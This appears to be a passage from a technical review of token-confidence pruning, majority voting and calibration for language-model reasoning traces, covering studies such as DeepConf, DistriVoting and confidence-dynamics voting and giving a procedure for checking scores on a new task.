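Token probabilities measure how predictable the next piece of text is, and most of the text in a trace doesn't decide the answer. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how much the answer token contributes to a trace's mean entropy. The traces came from Qwen2.5-7B, a small model without special reasoning training, on GPQA-Diamond, and averaged 602 tokens. Leaving out the answer token changed the mean entropy by 0.0005 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms). The mean over the whole trace differed from the answer token's entropy by 0.1695 nats. At that trace length, even an extra nat of uncertainty at the answer would move the mean by less than 0.002 nats.

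Average confidence therefore mostly reflects fluency. A task whose traces consist largely of set phrases should score high, and one whose traces are full of unusual names or symbols should score low, regardless of how many answers are right. Among traces for the same question, one that uses a familiar method that doesn't apply may well score higher than one that works through an unfamiliar method.

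Measuring confidence only at the answer token didn't help. Bahuguna sampled 64 traces per problem from the same model and measured the gap in log-probability between the chosen option letter and the next-best letter. Among traces that disagreed with the most common answer, the median margin was at least 20.4 nats, which makes the chosen letter about 700 million times as likely as the next-best one. Once a trace has argued for option C, the model is nearly certain to write "C", whether or not the argument was sound. Across all problems, margins above 10 nats were 5.9 percentage points more common among correct traces than incorrect ones, but within a problem they were 1.4 points less common, a difference indistinguishable from zero.

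Althoubi's results suggest that the relationship between confidence and correctness can reverse. In the six-signal score, the log-probability of the answer had a positive weight for Qwen3-8B with reasoning off and a negative weight with reasoning on. For Qwen3-32B, the weight was negative in both modes. A negative weight means that higher answer confidence was associated with wrong answers when the other five signals were held fixed. It doesn't establish that confidence alone had the same association.

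In *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) ran seven models on five multiple-choice benchmarks. They measured confidence as the probability each model gave its chosen option, and regressed it on the phrases in the reasoning. Phrases strongly linked to confidence often had almost no link to accuracy. Repetitions such as "option option" were associated with high confidence in several models. For one model, the phrases associated with low confidence included "km upstream" and "pythagorean theorem", which presumably just identify the kind of question.

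Whether the phrases cause the confidence is less clear. When Ozaki and colleagues told the models to avoid the confidence-raising phrases, ECE fell in six of the seven models, which they take as evidence of causation. But telling the models to use those phrases also lowered ECE in five of the seven. The instruction to avoid the phrases may have changed the reasoning in other ways, since it raised Qwen2.5's accuracy from 27% to 50%.

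### A mistake that most traces share

Correlated errors limit what any vote can do. Let $\bar X$ be the share of correct traces among N, and ρ the average correlation between the correctness of two traces. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance as

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar X) = \frac{p(1-p)}{N}\bigl(1 + (N-1)\rho\bigr)$$

With no correlation, this shrinks towards zero as N grows. With positive correlation it levels off at p(1−p)ρ. *Odds Law* (2026) expresses the same thing as an effective number of independent voters,

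$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

which can never exceed 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.1, 512 traces are worth 9.8 independent ones and 51 traces are worth 8.5. By this measure, discarding nine traces in ten costs very little, but the other 461 weren't contributing much either.

Traces sampled from one model for one question are independent draws, so the correlation must come from differences between questions. Some questions lead most traces to a wrong answer. *Odds Law* proves that with two possible answers, the vote's error rate tends towards the share of questions on which a trace is more likely to be wrong than right.

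Bahuguna compared a vote over 64 traces with a single trace on each GPQA-Diamond problem. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the problems with Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% with Llama-3-8B. Overall accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9%, because large gains on a minority of problems outweighed the losses.

Different models can also make the same mistake, and traces from one model have even more in common than traces from different models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

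Pruning can in principle correct the answer to such a question. If 10% of the traces are right and 60% share one mistake, pruning has to keep correct traces at more than six times the rate of the mistaken ones. This is difficult because a mistake that most traces make is probably one that the model generates easily, and it would then get high token confidence. On a new subject with its own popular misconceptions, w can therefore exceed c even though the score worked well on maths.

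### Hesitation that corrects and hesitation that doesn't

In the egg problem, one trace might reach $24, continue with "wait, she also eats three for breakfast", and end at the correct answer of $18. Another might stop at $24. A score that penalises hesitation will rank the second trace higher, even though its answer is wrong.

On average, though, incorrect traces do contain more hesitation. In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) measured how likely a model is to start a new paragraph with a given word. For R1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, the probability of "Wait" was 25.75% in incorrect traces and 15.40% in correct ones.

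Hwang and colleagues also found that models use "wait" in two ways. They stopped traces at many points and measured the probability of the right answer, which tends to jump suddenly rather than climb steadily. A "wait" before the jump usually reconsiders the approach, and one after it usually re-checks a decision the model has already made. If confidence dips at the first kind, DeepConf's lowest group confidence rule could halt the trace just before it reaches the answer. On a task where first attempts usually succeed, a dip is more likely to mean confusion, so halting makes sense.

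Whether a word is a good or bad sign also depends on how the model was trained. R1-32B and QwQ-32B probably both start from Qwen2.5-32B, yet a paragraph beginning with "The" was a good sign in R1-32B and a bad sign in QwQ-32B. Model size mattered much less. R1 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters had nearly the same lists of good and bad words.

The relationship between a trace's wording and its correctness can change with the task. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) compared correct and incorrect traces after adjusting for length, model and item. Hedging was denser in wrong traces on H-ARC, a set of abstract grid puzzles, but the difference on a second task, Cortes, was not statistically significant. Lexical variety, the number of different words divided by the total, was higher in wrong traces on H-ARC but higher in correct traces on Cortes.

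Part of the apparent value of hesitation comes from length, since longer traces contain more hedging words. For Qwen3-8B on 500 competition maths problems, Althoubi found that a count of hedging words had an AUROC of 0.807, which fell to 0.474 after removing the effect of length.

### Long traces have more chances to fail

A minimum over windows penalises length even if confidence has no connection with correctness. Suppose that each window of a trace has a probability q of falling below the threshold, independently of the others. A trace with m windows is then cut with probability

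$$1 - (1-q)^m$$

With q = 1%, pruning cuts a trace of 10 windows 10% of the time and a trace of 50 windows 40% of the time. This is a simplification because real windows overlap. Two neighbouring windows of 2,048 tokens share all but one token, so they nearly always pass or fail together. The formula is more accurate if m counts non-overlapping stretches of 2,048 tokens, although confidence in adjacent stretches is probably related too.

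The effect on accuracy depends on which traces are long. With 40% of traces correct, there are two opposite cases:

| Correct traces | Wrong traces | c | w | Accuracy after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 windows | 50 windows | 0.90 | 0.61 | 50% |
| 50 windows | 10 windows | 0.61 | 0.90 | 31% |

Pruning by a score that contains no information about correctness beyond what length provides gains ten points in the first case and loses nine in the second.

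Incorrect traces are usually longer than correct ones. *U-Space* (2026) found that the median incorrect trace was between 1.33 and 4.79 times as long as the median correct trace across its four benchmarks, though the two groups overlapped heavily. These figures pool traces from many questions, so part of the gap must reflect differences between easy and hard questions. Pruning can't use that part, because it chooses among traces for the same question.

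Length also transfers poorly between tasks. In Althoubi's data, its AUROC ranged from 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended maths and from 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. In six of the eight models, its performance dropped more on new benchmarks than that of any other signal tested. The second row of the table becomes realistic on a task where a shortcut leads to a tempting wrong answer and the right answer takes a long enumeration, or where only the more careful traces include checks.

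Resetting the threshold for each question doesn't remove the penalty on long traces, because the warm-up traces are scored by the same minimum and the long ones still tend to rank lowest. Averaging over the whole trace avoids this built-in bias because a mean, unlike a minimum, doesn't tend to fall as the trace gets longer. Tail confidence also avoids it because it covers only the last 2,048 tokens of any trace.

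### Training the model changes the signal

Updating the model can remove the benefit of filtering, even if the questions stay the same. In *Adapter Thickets*, Williams, Tureci and Narasimhan (2026) studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check. They trained adapters, small sets of extra weights, for four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They took a vote over 160 traces per problem on five sets of maths and logic problems.

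Full training raised the accuracy of a single trace on all four models, by 0.7 to 9.7 points. But on three of them, it made the majority vote less accurate than the untrained model's, by up to 4.8 points. The traces' mistakes had become more alike. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between errors rose from 0.28 early in training to 0.46 at the end, while the accuracy of the majority vote peaked at 58.5% and then fell to 51.5%.

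Williams and colleagues then filtered four pools of traces by average log-probability and took a plain vote over the traces that remained. The pools came from the untrained model, the fully trained adapter, the same adapter stopped early, and a "thicket", which is a group of adapters each trained on a different part of the data. They tested sixteen settings, combining each of the four models with four ways of dividing the 160 traces into groups.

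| Pool | Average change from filtering (points) | Settings where accuracy rose | Fell | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thicket | +0.53 | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| Untrained model | +0.51 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Adapter stopped early | +0.43 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Fully trained adapter | +0.01 | 6 | 6 | 4 |

Filtering helped three of the four pools and had no average effect on the one with the most correlated errors. Williams and colleagues suggest that full training leaves too little disagreement to filter. Correct traces still had a higher median log-probability than incorrect ones in every pool they plotted, so the score had not reversed.

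The even split for the fully trained adapter is less evidence than it looks, because its 16 settings regroup the same traces from four models. The gains in the other pools are also only about half a point, and Williams and colleagues needed labelled questions to get them. They chose how many traces to keep by testing each option, including no filtering, on other problems from the same benchmark. Someone facing a new task without labels couldn't do this.

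Training can also improve the confidence signal. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared ordinary reinforcement learning with a version that also rewards useful confidence scores during the reasoning. Single traces were almost equally accurate under the two methods, but weighting votes by confidence helped the model trained with the added reward more.

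### When theory says that filtering helps

Under Condorcet's jury theorem, if voters choose independently between two options and each is right more than half the time, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as the number of voters grows. *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (Karge, 2026) extends the theorem to voters who abstain when they lack confidence.

Each of N agents has a fixed but unknown probability $p_i$ of being right. It attempts T − 1 practice tasks, learns after each whether it was right, and updates its estimate of $p_i$. On the final task it votes only if it is confident enough that $p_i$ exceeds one half. If $d_i$ is the probability that agent i votes, the majority is right with probability at least

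$$1 - \exp\left(-\frac{\bigl(\sum_i (2p_i-1)\,d_i\bigr)^2}{2\sum_i \bigl((T-1)(2p_i-1)^2+4\bigr)}\right)$$

This tends to 1 as the number of agents grows, as long as their average competence stays above one half by a fixed margin and the confidence requirement doesn't become so strict that competent agents stop voting. The proof also assumes that agents' answers are independent and that the practice tasks and the final task come from the same distribution.

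One of Karge's simulations has 50 agents and 19 practice tasks. Half the agents are right 75% of the time and the other half 35%. At a confidence requirement of 0.5, an agent votes if it got at least 10 practice tasks right. About 99% of the strong agents and 9% of the weak ones do. The majority is then right about 99% of the time, compared with 73% if everyone votes. The formula guarantees only 17%, because it covers the worst case. In the terms used for pruning, c is 0.70 and w is 0.34. When Karge made the requirement very strict, even strong agents began to abstain and the vote got worse.

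The filter works here because the agents differ in ability and their confidence comes from graded practice. Each agent decides whether to vote before it sees the final task, so it is equally likely to vote whether its answer will be right or wrong. The gap between c and w therefore comes entirely from excluding weak agents. If every agent had the same ability, c would equal w, and filtering would only reduce the number of votes. Traces sampled from one model for one question do not differ in ability in this way, and they have no track record.

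Token confidence must instead separate correct traces from incorrect ones by reflecting something in the trace itself, and the theorem does not guarantee that it can. Karge leaves correlated voters and tests on language models to future work.

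## Checking whether the score still ranks traces correctly

Since theory doesn't guarantee a useful ranking, an operator has to measure it, using labelled questions from the new task.

### The test

1. Sample a set of traces, say 64, for each labelled question, with the same model and settings that the service will use. Let every trace finish, including those that the pruning rule would halt, because an unfinished trace has no answer to mark.
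2. Mark each trace right or wrong. Count traces without a readable answer separately.
3. Score each trace using only the tokens that the rule will have when it decides. If the rule prunes at 2,048 tokens, a score computed from the whole trace is irrelevant.
4. For each question with both right and wrong traces, compute the AUROC, which is the share of right–wrong pairs in which the right trace scores higher. Then average over questions.
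5. Prune each question's traces at the planned retention ratio. Compare accuracy among the kept traces with accuracy among all of them, which is what random pruning would leave on average.
6. Compare the vote after pruning with a vote over the same number of traces chosen at random, repeating the random draw many times.

Steps 5 and 6 are necessary because a good AUROC doesn't guarantee that pruning will help at a particular retention ratio.

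The random draw in step 6 matters because a vote over fewer traces is less reliable in any case. If the pruned vote does worse than the full vote, the score may be misleading or there may be too few votes left. The only way to tell which is to compare the pruned vote with a vote over a random sample of the same size.

The precision of step 4 depends mainly on the number of mixed questions, meaning those with both right and wrong traces, since other questions contribute nothing. If the AUROC varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.2, then 100 mixed questions give a standard error of 0.02, and an average of 0.55 is convincingly above chance. With 25 mixed questions, the standard error is 0.04, and an average of 0.55 could easily be luck.

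### Pooling questions can hide a reversed ranking

Pooling traces from all questions can make a score look useful even if it ranks every question's traces backwards. Take two questions with ten traces each:

| Question | Right traces | Wrong traces | AUROC within the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8, all scoring 17 | 2, both scoring 18 | 0 |
| Hard | 2, both scoring 13 | 8, all scoring 14 | 0 |

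The pooled set has ten right and ten wrong traces, which make 100 right-wrong pairs. The right trace scores higher in 64 of them, so the pooled AUROC is 0.64. All 64 pairs match a right trace from the easy question with a wrong trace from the hard one, so they don't matter for pruning, which compares traces from the same question.

Accuracy among the kept traces has the same problem. A single threshold of 16 for both questions keeps all the easy traces and none of the hard ones, so pooled accuracy rises from 50% to 80%. But the vote on the easy question hasn't changed, and the hard question has no votes left. Keeping the top five traces of each question instead lowers accuracy from 80% to 60% on the easy question and from 20% to zero on the hard one, which shows that the score ranks traces incorrectly within each question.

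### The model's own probability that its answer is true

One confidence signal, P(True), is the probability a model assigns to "true" when asked whether its answer is true. Sakai, Song and Larson (2026) tested it in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* using Qwen3-1.7B, a small model with 1.7 billion parameters. The model wrote 128 traces for each of 12,032 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 14 subjects. The researchers split each question's traces into 16 groups of eight and took each group's most common answer as one vote. About 35.4% of the votes were right.

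| Score for each group | Pooled AUROC | Accuracy of the top-scoring quarter |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.472 | 32.1% |
| P(True) averaged over the group's eight traces | 0.614 | 51.4% |
| Agreement among the eight answers | 0.705 | 58.8% |

Keeping the top quarter by P(True) was slightly worse than keeping a quarter at random. The ratio c/w from the previous section was about 0.86, so the filter kept correct votes a little less often than wrong ones. Sakai and colleagues attribute this to sampling a small model at a temperature of 1.5, which makes its output unusually random.

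The result doesn't mean that P(True) is useless in general. Averaging it over eight traces raised it above chance, and a similar signal was the best in Taubenfeld and colleagues' comparison, so a signal that does well in one setting can be useless in another.

Agreement did much better than P(True), but its AUROC also pools questions, and groups agree more on easy questions. Within a single question, wrong answers can have higher agreement than correct ones. On one engineering question, seven groups chose the correct option, B, and seven chose A. The groups that chose A agreed more closely among themselves, so weighting votes by agreement returned the wrong answer.

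### An apparent inversion that came from the scoring

An AUROC far below 0.5 may indicate a fault in the test. *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (Cacioli, 2026) reported an AUROC of 0.031 for DeepSeek-R1 (671B). Twenty models answered 524 questions, then chose whether to keep or withdraw each answer and whether to bet on it. Cacioli combined the two choices into a four-level confidence score. R1's wrong answers almost always scored higher than its right ones.

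*Screen Before You Interpret* (Cacioli, 2026) withdrew the result in November. The inversion came from 72 questions that asked for free text instead of a choice between two options. R1 declined to answer 71 of them. The test software recorded each refusal as "keep" and "bet" by default, and the grader marked it wrong, so all 71 counted as confident errors.

On the remaining 452 questions, R1 withdrew 95% of its right answers, so its decisions were useless as a filter. It made only six errors, too few to show whether withdrawing was related to being wrong. R1 bet on five of the six errors but on only 39% of its right answers, which still hints at an inversion. The two decisions combined had an AUROC of 0.319 (95% interval 0.22 to 0.50).

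R1's result was quite different when it stated its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.769 for R1 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark. Across the twenty models that took both tests, AUROCs on one did not correlate with AUROCs on the other. An operator should therefore test the signal in the exact form the pruning rule will use.

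The MMLU data had a similar fault at first. For GPT-OSS-120B, 980 of the 1,500 confidence values were a default of 50 that the software inserted when it couldn't read the model's reply. Removing these defaults raised the AUROC from 0.530 to 0.800. Someone testing a pruning score could make the same mistake by marking traces that hit the length limit as wrong, or by giving a default score to traces with missing token probabilities.

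In the corrected MMLU data, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers best on applied and professional subjects. The AUROC there was 0.750, compared with 0.662 on natural science and 0.655 on formal reasoning, averaged over 33 models from Gemma 3 1B to the largest commercial systems. Difficulty doesn't explain this order, because accuracy was lowest on the applied subjects. Each model gave only one answer per question, so the figures don't measure how well confidence would rank different traces of the same question.

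### Token confidence near the end of a trace

*Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* tested DeepConf's token confidence on four kinds of question. Most of the traces came from a DeepSeek-R1 model with 1.5 billion parameters. The study also introduced NeuralConf, a small network trained to predict whether a trace is correct from its sequence of token confidences alone.

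Tail confidence separated right traces from wrong ones on grade-school maths (GSM8K), competition maths (MATH) and the science and maths subjects of MMLU. On ReClor, a set of multiple-choice questions about logical arguments, its AUROC was only modestly above 0.5, which is chance level, and averaging over a longer stretch of the trace hardly helped. NeuralConf did a little better on ReClor but was still close to chance. With a 7-billion-parameter model both improved, although tail confidence depended heavily on how long a stretch was averaged.

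ReClor questions have a few plausible options, so a fluent trace can still reach the wrong answer. This fits the previous section, where token probabilities measured fluency more than correctness. The AUROCs apparently pool traces from different questions, so the score may rank traces from the same question even less accurately.

A second experiment used a 64-token sliding window to find where in a trace the signal was strongest. The AUROC was generally higher for windows nearer the end. The last part of a trace also had a higher AUROC than a first part of the same length. This held on GSM8K, MATH and MMLU.

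This supports Fu and colleagues' finding that early tokens poorly predict whether a trace succeeds, and it limits what early pruning can save. Pruning a 10,000-token trace at token 2,048 saves about 80% of its tokens, but the score then depends only on the opening. Waiting until token 8,000 gives a better score but saves only 20%. Confidence at the very end, when pruning can save few tokens, may be informative partly because the model has already reached an answer.

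The same study compared votes after filtering 128 finished traces per question. The table gives accuracy in per cent on 300 questions per benchmark:

| Votes counted | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU (science and maths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 128 traces | 93.3 | 94.7 | 81.7 |
| Top 90% by tail confidence | 93.7 | 94.7 | 82.0 |
| Top 10% by tail confidence | 92.3 | 93.7 | 74.7 |
| Top 90% by bottom-10% confidence | 93.7 | 94.7 | 81.3 |
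| Top 10% by bottom-10% confidence | 92.0 | 92.7 | 73.3 |

The loss of seven or eight points on MMLU may have occurred because the filter favoured wrong traces or because 13 votes were too few. The study suggests that the small number of votes was the cause, but it did not compare the filtered traces with a random sample of 13.

A rough calculation suggests that having fewer votes can't explain the whole loss. On a question with two possible answers and 60% of traces right, a vote over 128 traces is right 99% of the time, and a vote over 13 random ones is right 77% of the time. Random pruning would lose 22 points on such questions, so about a third of the questions would have to be that close to produce a seven-point loss. Random pruning would also gain 22 points on questions where only 40% of traces are right, which would offset part of the loss. So the filter probably did worse than random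 pruning on this benchmark.

### Choosing actions on websites

In the maths experiments the model answers once, but an agent that uses a website has to choose several actions in a row. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (Lee, Erdogan and colleagues, 2026) applied DeepConf to such an agent. At each step, GPT-OSS-120B proposed several candidate actions, such as clicking a button or typing a search. DeepConf filtered and weighted these candidates by token confidence, and the agent carried out the winning action. DeepConf therefore ranked proposals for a single step rather than complete attempts at the task.

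The agents worked on 165 tasks from WebArena-Lite, 300 from Online-Mind2Web, which has the longest tasks, and 341 from GoBrowse, which has the easiest. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed:

| Tasks | Candidates per step | Majority vote | Average confidence | Tail confidence | Lowest-confidence windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena-Lite | 5 | 42.4 | 42.0 | 40.4 | 42.6 |
| WebArena-Lite | 10 | 43.2 | 43.8 | 42.4 | 40.6 |
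| Online-Mind2Web | 5 | 20.2 | 20.7 | 19.3 | 19.7 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 10 | 17.9 | 20.0 | 18.7 | 18.3 |
| GoBrowse | 5 | 87.8 | 89.4 | 88.3 | 88.1 |
| GoBrowse | 10 | 88.0 | 89.1 | 86.6 | 89.0 |
| GoBrowse | 20 | 87.8 | 90.3 | 88.1 | 88.2 |

Average confidence beat the majority vote in six of the seven rows, which suggests a small real benefit, but the margins are narrow. On WebArena-Lite, the gain of 0.6 points is one task out of 165. On Online-Mind2Web, the gain of 2.1 points is about six tasks in a single run, and each figure has a standard error of more than two points. On the two harder benchmarks, the other two scores hurt as often as they helped.

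DeepConf completed between 18.3% and 24.7% of tasks on Online-Mind2Web, with its best result coming from only three candidates per step. An agent that took the first action it generated completed 22.6%, more than DeepConf did with five or ten candidates. Much of the problem came from the voting. Lee and colleagues suggest that on long tasks the votes split between actions that are worded differently but do the same thing.

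A second call to the same model worked better on these tasks. This "arbiter" read the page and the five candidates, then chose one, and the agent completed 27.4% of tasks. On WebArena-Lite, the arbiter scored 42.8%, barely above the majority vote's 42.4%, so its advantage also depended on the task. It sometimes overruled a nearly unanimous vote. When Lee and colleagues called the arbiter only if the votes were split, success rose to 47.9% on WebArena-Lite and 32.0% on Online-Mind2Web. They used the same tasks to choose the best threshold for calling a vote split, which inflates both figures. Averaged over all the thresholds they tried, the WebArena-Lite result was 45.6%.

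These figures show that token confidence added little on the harder web tasks, but not whether it ranked the candidates poorly or ranked them well without changing the vote. None of the figures is an AUROC, and Lee and colleagues didn't compare DeepConf with random filtering.

### Better results from finished traces

The most favourable evidence comes from methods that use token confidence more fully once every trace is complete. *Believe Your Model* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced DistriVoting, which chooses a different cut-off for each question. It fits two overlapping bell curves to the question's confidence scores and keeps the traces that belong to the higher-confidence curve. It then uses the discarded traces to pick a likely wrong answer, and removes traces with that answer from the kept group unless the kept group also favours it. Finally, it chooses an answer by a weighted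 vote among the remaining traces.

The method improved accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, the graduate-level science questions on which DeepConf gave mixed results. Each vote started from 128 traces, and accuracy is in per cent:

| Method | DeepSeek-R1-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain vote | 67.5 | 70.3 |
| Confidence-weighted vote, all traces | 67.7 | 70.6 |
| Confidence-weighted vote, top half | 68.6 | 72.0 |
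| Confidence-weighted vote, higher curve only | 69.6 | 72.4 |
| DistriVoting | 69.8 | 72.7 |

Both models improved by more than two points over the plain vote, which is four or five of the 198 questions. They improved by one or two questions over keeping the top half. On the maths contest HMMT 2025, DistriVoting raised DeepSeek-R1-8B from 69.1% to 82.6%, but raised Qwen3-32B by only 2.3 points.

Yang and colleagues also report accuracy among the kept traces, which is close to step 5 of the test. For DeepSeek-R1-8B, keeping only traces from the higher curve raised accuracy from 60.4% to 76.7% on HMMT 2025 and from 64.5% to 71.7% on GPQA-Diamond. Random pruning would have left both unchanged. If the averages give each question equal weight, this is good evidence that token confidence ranked traces usefully on both maths and science questions, though less so on science.

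The filter still classified individual traces poorly. Across all five benchmarks, it classified 60% of them correctly as right or wrong, while marking every trace as right would have been 69% accurate. It helped anyway because a vote can improve even when the filter removes many right traces, as long as it removes a larger share of the wrong ones.

With Qwen3-8B, Yang and colleagues tried every retention ratio in steps of one percentage point, and the best values for the five benchmarks were 6%, 9%, 36%, 42% and 96%. A fixed ratio tuned on one benchmark could easily have been a bad choice for another.

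Confidence-dynamics voting looks at how confidence changes during a trace. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics*, found that token confidence tends to rise more between the start and the end of right traces than of wrong ones. They score each trace by its average confidence plus a multiple of the rise, and each answer by the mean score of its traces times the square root of their number:

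$$s = C_{\text{avg}} + \beta\,(C_{\text{last 10\%}} - C_{\text{first 10\%}}) \qquad R(a) = \sqrt{V(a)}\;\bar{s}_a$$

Here V(a) is the number of traces that give answer a, and $\bar{s}_a$ is their mean score. The square root makes it easier for a minority to win. Suppose β is 10, and 100 traces give one answer while 36 give another, all with an average confidence of 16. If confidence rises by 0.2 in the first group and by 2 in the second, the mean scores are 18 and 36. The totals are 10 × 18 = 180 and 6 × 36 = 216, so the smaller group wins.

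The main tests used four models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on four maths contests. The new method averaged 74.6% accuracy, compared with 69.2% for a plain vote and 72.9% for DeepConf with tail confidence and 10% retention. It did better than DeepConf in six of the 16 combinations of model and contest, worse in one and the same in nine, for a net gain of eight correct answers out of 480. Using only the final confidence, without subtracting the starting confidence, lowered the average to 70.2%, so the change in confidence contained information that the final level did not. Wang, Liu and colleagues also ran a smaller test on GPQA-Diamond with DeepSeek-R1-8B, and present it as evidence that the method extends beyond maths.

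Neither method saves tokens in this form, since both must generate every trace to the end. Confidence-dynamics voting also needs labelled questions to set β, which was 10 for two of the models and 3 for the other two. It may not work with every model. Wang, Liu and colleagues left out the Qwen3 family because its training controls output entropy, which they say disrupts the pattern the method relies on.

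## Checking whether confidence still matches accuracy

DeepConf resets its threshold for every question, so a uniform rise or fall in confidence doesn't affect it. Other uses of confidence depend on the value itself, and a new task can make them fail even if the ranking tested in the previous section stays the same.

### When the value matters as well as the order

The decision to accept or decline an answer depends directly on calibration. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs L, and passing the question to a person is worth 0. Accepting an answer that is right with probability p gains p − (1 − p)L on average, which is positive if

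$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the service should accept only answers with a probability of being right above 0.9. If answers with a confidence of 0.9 are right only 60% of the time on a new task, accepting one does an average net harm of three times the benefit of a right answer. An early-exit rule with a fixed confidence threshold has the same weakness, because stopping means accepting a provisional answer.

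Agreement among samples can also fail as a rule for accepting answers. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested it on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. When at least 80% of samples agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time for GPT-4.1 and 50% for a smaller model. Bahuguna found that when Llama-3-8B's samples agreed most, the majority answer was right only 28.6% of the time, less often than when agreement was low.

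Weighted votes also depend on the confidence values. Suppose two traces end in the answer 60 with a confidence of 0.5 each, and three end in 48 with a confidence of 0.3 each. Then 60 wins by 1.0 to 0.9. If every score is 0.3 higher on a new task, the traces keep their order, but 48 wins by 1.8 to 1.6.

The weighting that Taubenfeld and colleagues used avoids this particular failure. They divide each score by a constant T and take exponentials:

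$$w_i = \frac{e^{c_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{c_j/T}}$$

Adding the same amount to every score no longer affects the vote. With T = 0.2, a trace that answers 60 counts 2.7 times as much as one that answers 48, so 60 wins. But the right T depends on how far apart the scores are. If a new task narrows the gap from 0.2 to 0.05, the factor drops to 1.3, and 48 wins because it has three traces to 60's two. Taubenfeld and colleagues tuned T on a tenth of the data from the four benchmarks they tested, so their results don't show how well a value of T transfers to a new task.

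To check calibration on a new task, an operator should look at accuracy near the threshold, because expected calibration error (ECE) averages over all scores and can hide a gap there. If 100 answers to different questions have a confidence of about 0.9 and 80 are right, the standard error is 4 percentage points, so the 10-point shortfall is probably real. If there are only 20 answers and 16 are right, the standard error is 9 points, and chance could easily explain the same shortfall.

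### Calibration that holds at home and fails elsewhere

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) showed in an early large-scale study that calibration got worse as the test data moved further from the training data. Good calibration on the original data did not guarantee good calibration after the shift.

For reasoning models, the clearest example comes from Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*. Their method needs no labels:

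1. Sample two responses to each of several hundred questions, and record whether the two answers match.
2. Compute a score for the first response, such as its average token probability.
3. Fit a rising step function (isotonic regression) from the score to the rate of agreement. If 50 questions have scores close to 0.8 and the answers match on 35 of them, a score of 0.8 becomes a confidence of about 0.70.
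4. In use, generate one response and read its confidence off the step function.

The match rate estimates how often the model would repeat its answer, which serves as a stand-in for accuracy. A second version replaces the token probability in step 2 with a small model that predicts agreement from the language model's internal activations. The table gives the average ECE, using up to nine reasoning models:

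| Confidence score | Maths, same dataset | Maths, other dataset | Factual and science questions, same dataset | Factual and science questions, other dataset | Maths, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw token probability | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.293 | 0.290 | 0.135 |
| Recalibrated token probability | 0.045 | 0.140 | 0.094 | 0.180 | 0.081 |
| Recalibrated agreement predictor | 0.046 | 0.095 | 0.119 | 0.157 | 0.076 |
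| Agreement among 100 new samples | 0.037 | 0.035 | 0.144 | 0.141 | 0.045 |

Under the language shift, both recalibrated scores had an ECE of about 0.08, compared with 0.14 for raw token probabilities. But when the shift was between maths datasets, recalibrating token probabilities raised their ECE by about 40% on the new dataset, even though it had cut ECE by more than half on the original one.

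Zollo and colleagues suggest that token probability relates to agreement differently across datasets. Suppose a score of 0.85 goes with 90% agreement on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, but 60% on PolyMath, a multilingual set. A step function fitted on GSM8K would then assign that score a confidence of 0.9 on both datasets. The datasets do differ in difficulty for some of the models, such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which was right 87% of the time on GSM8K and 46% on PolyMath.

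Neither of the obvious checks would have caught the reversal. On the original dataset, the two recalibrated scores were about equally good, at 0.045 and 0.046. A ranking test on the new dataset would also have missed it, because a rising step function can create ties but can't put a lower-scoring trace above a higher-scoring one. Detecting that the values are wrong requires labelled answers from the new dataset.

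The maths result averages two transfers, GSM8K to PolyMath and back, and none of the experiments moves from maths to a quite different subject. Fresh sampling doesn't eliminate miscalibration on factual questions, where even agreement among 100 samples had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.14. Models presumably repeat some false facts consistently, and a method that learns from agreement will assign them high confidence.

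### Stated confidence and internal signals

Many commercial services don't expose token probabilities, so an operator may have only the confidence the model states in its reply. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, compared this stated confidence with the probability the model gave its chosen option. Across 30 models and eight classification tasks, the question-level correlation between the two averaged only 0.135. Instruction-tuned models were worse calibrated than their base versions, with an ECE of 0.287 compared with 0.191. Adding praise, criticism or irrelevant text to the prompt raised stated confidence without bringing it closer to the internal probability.

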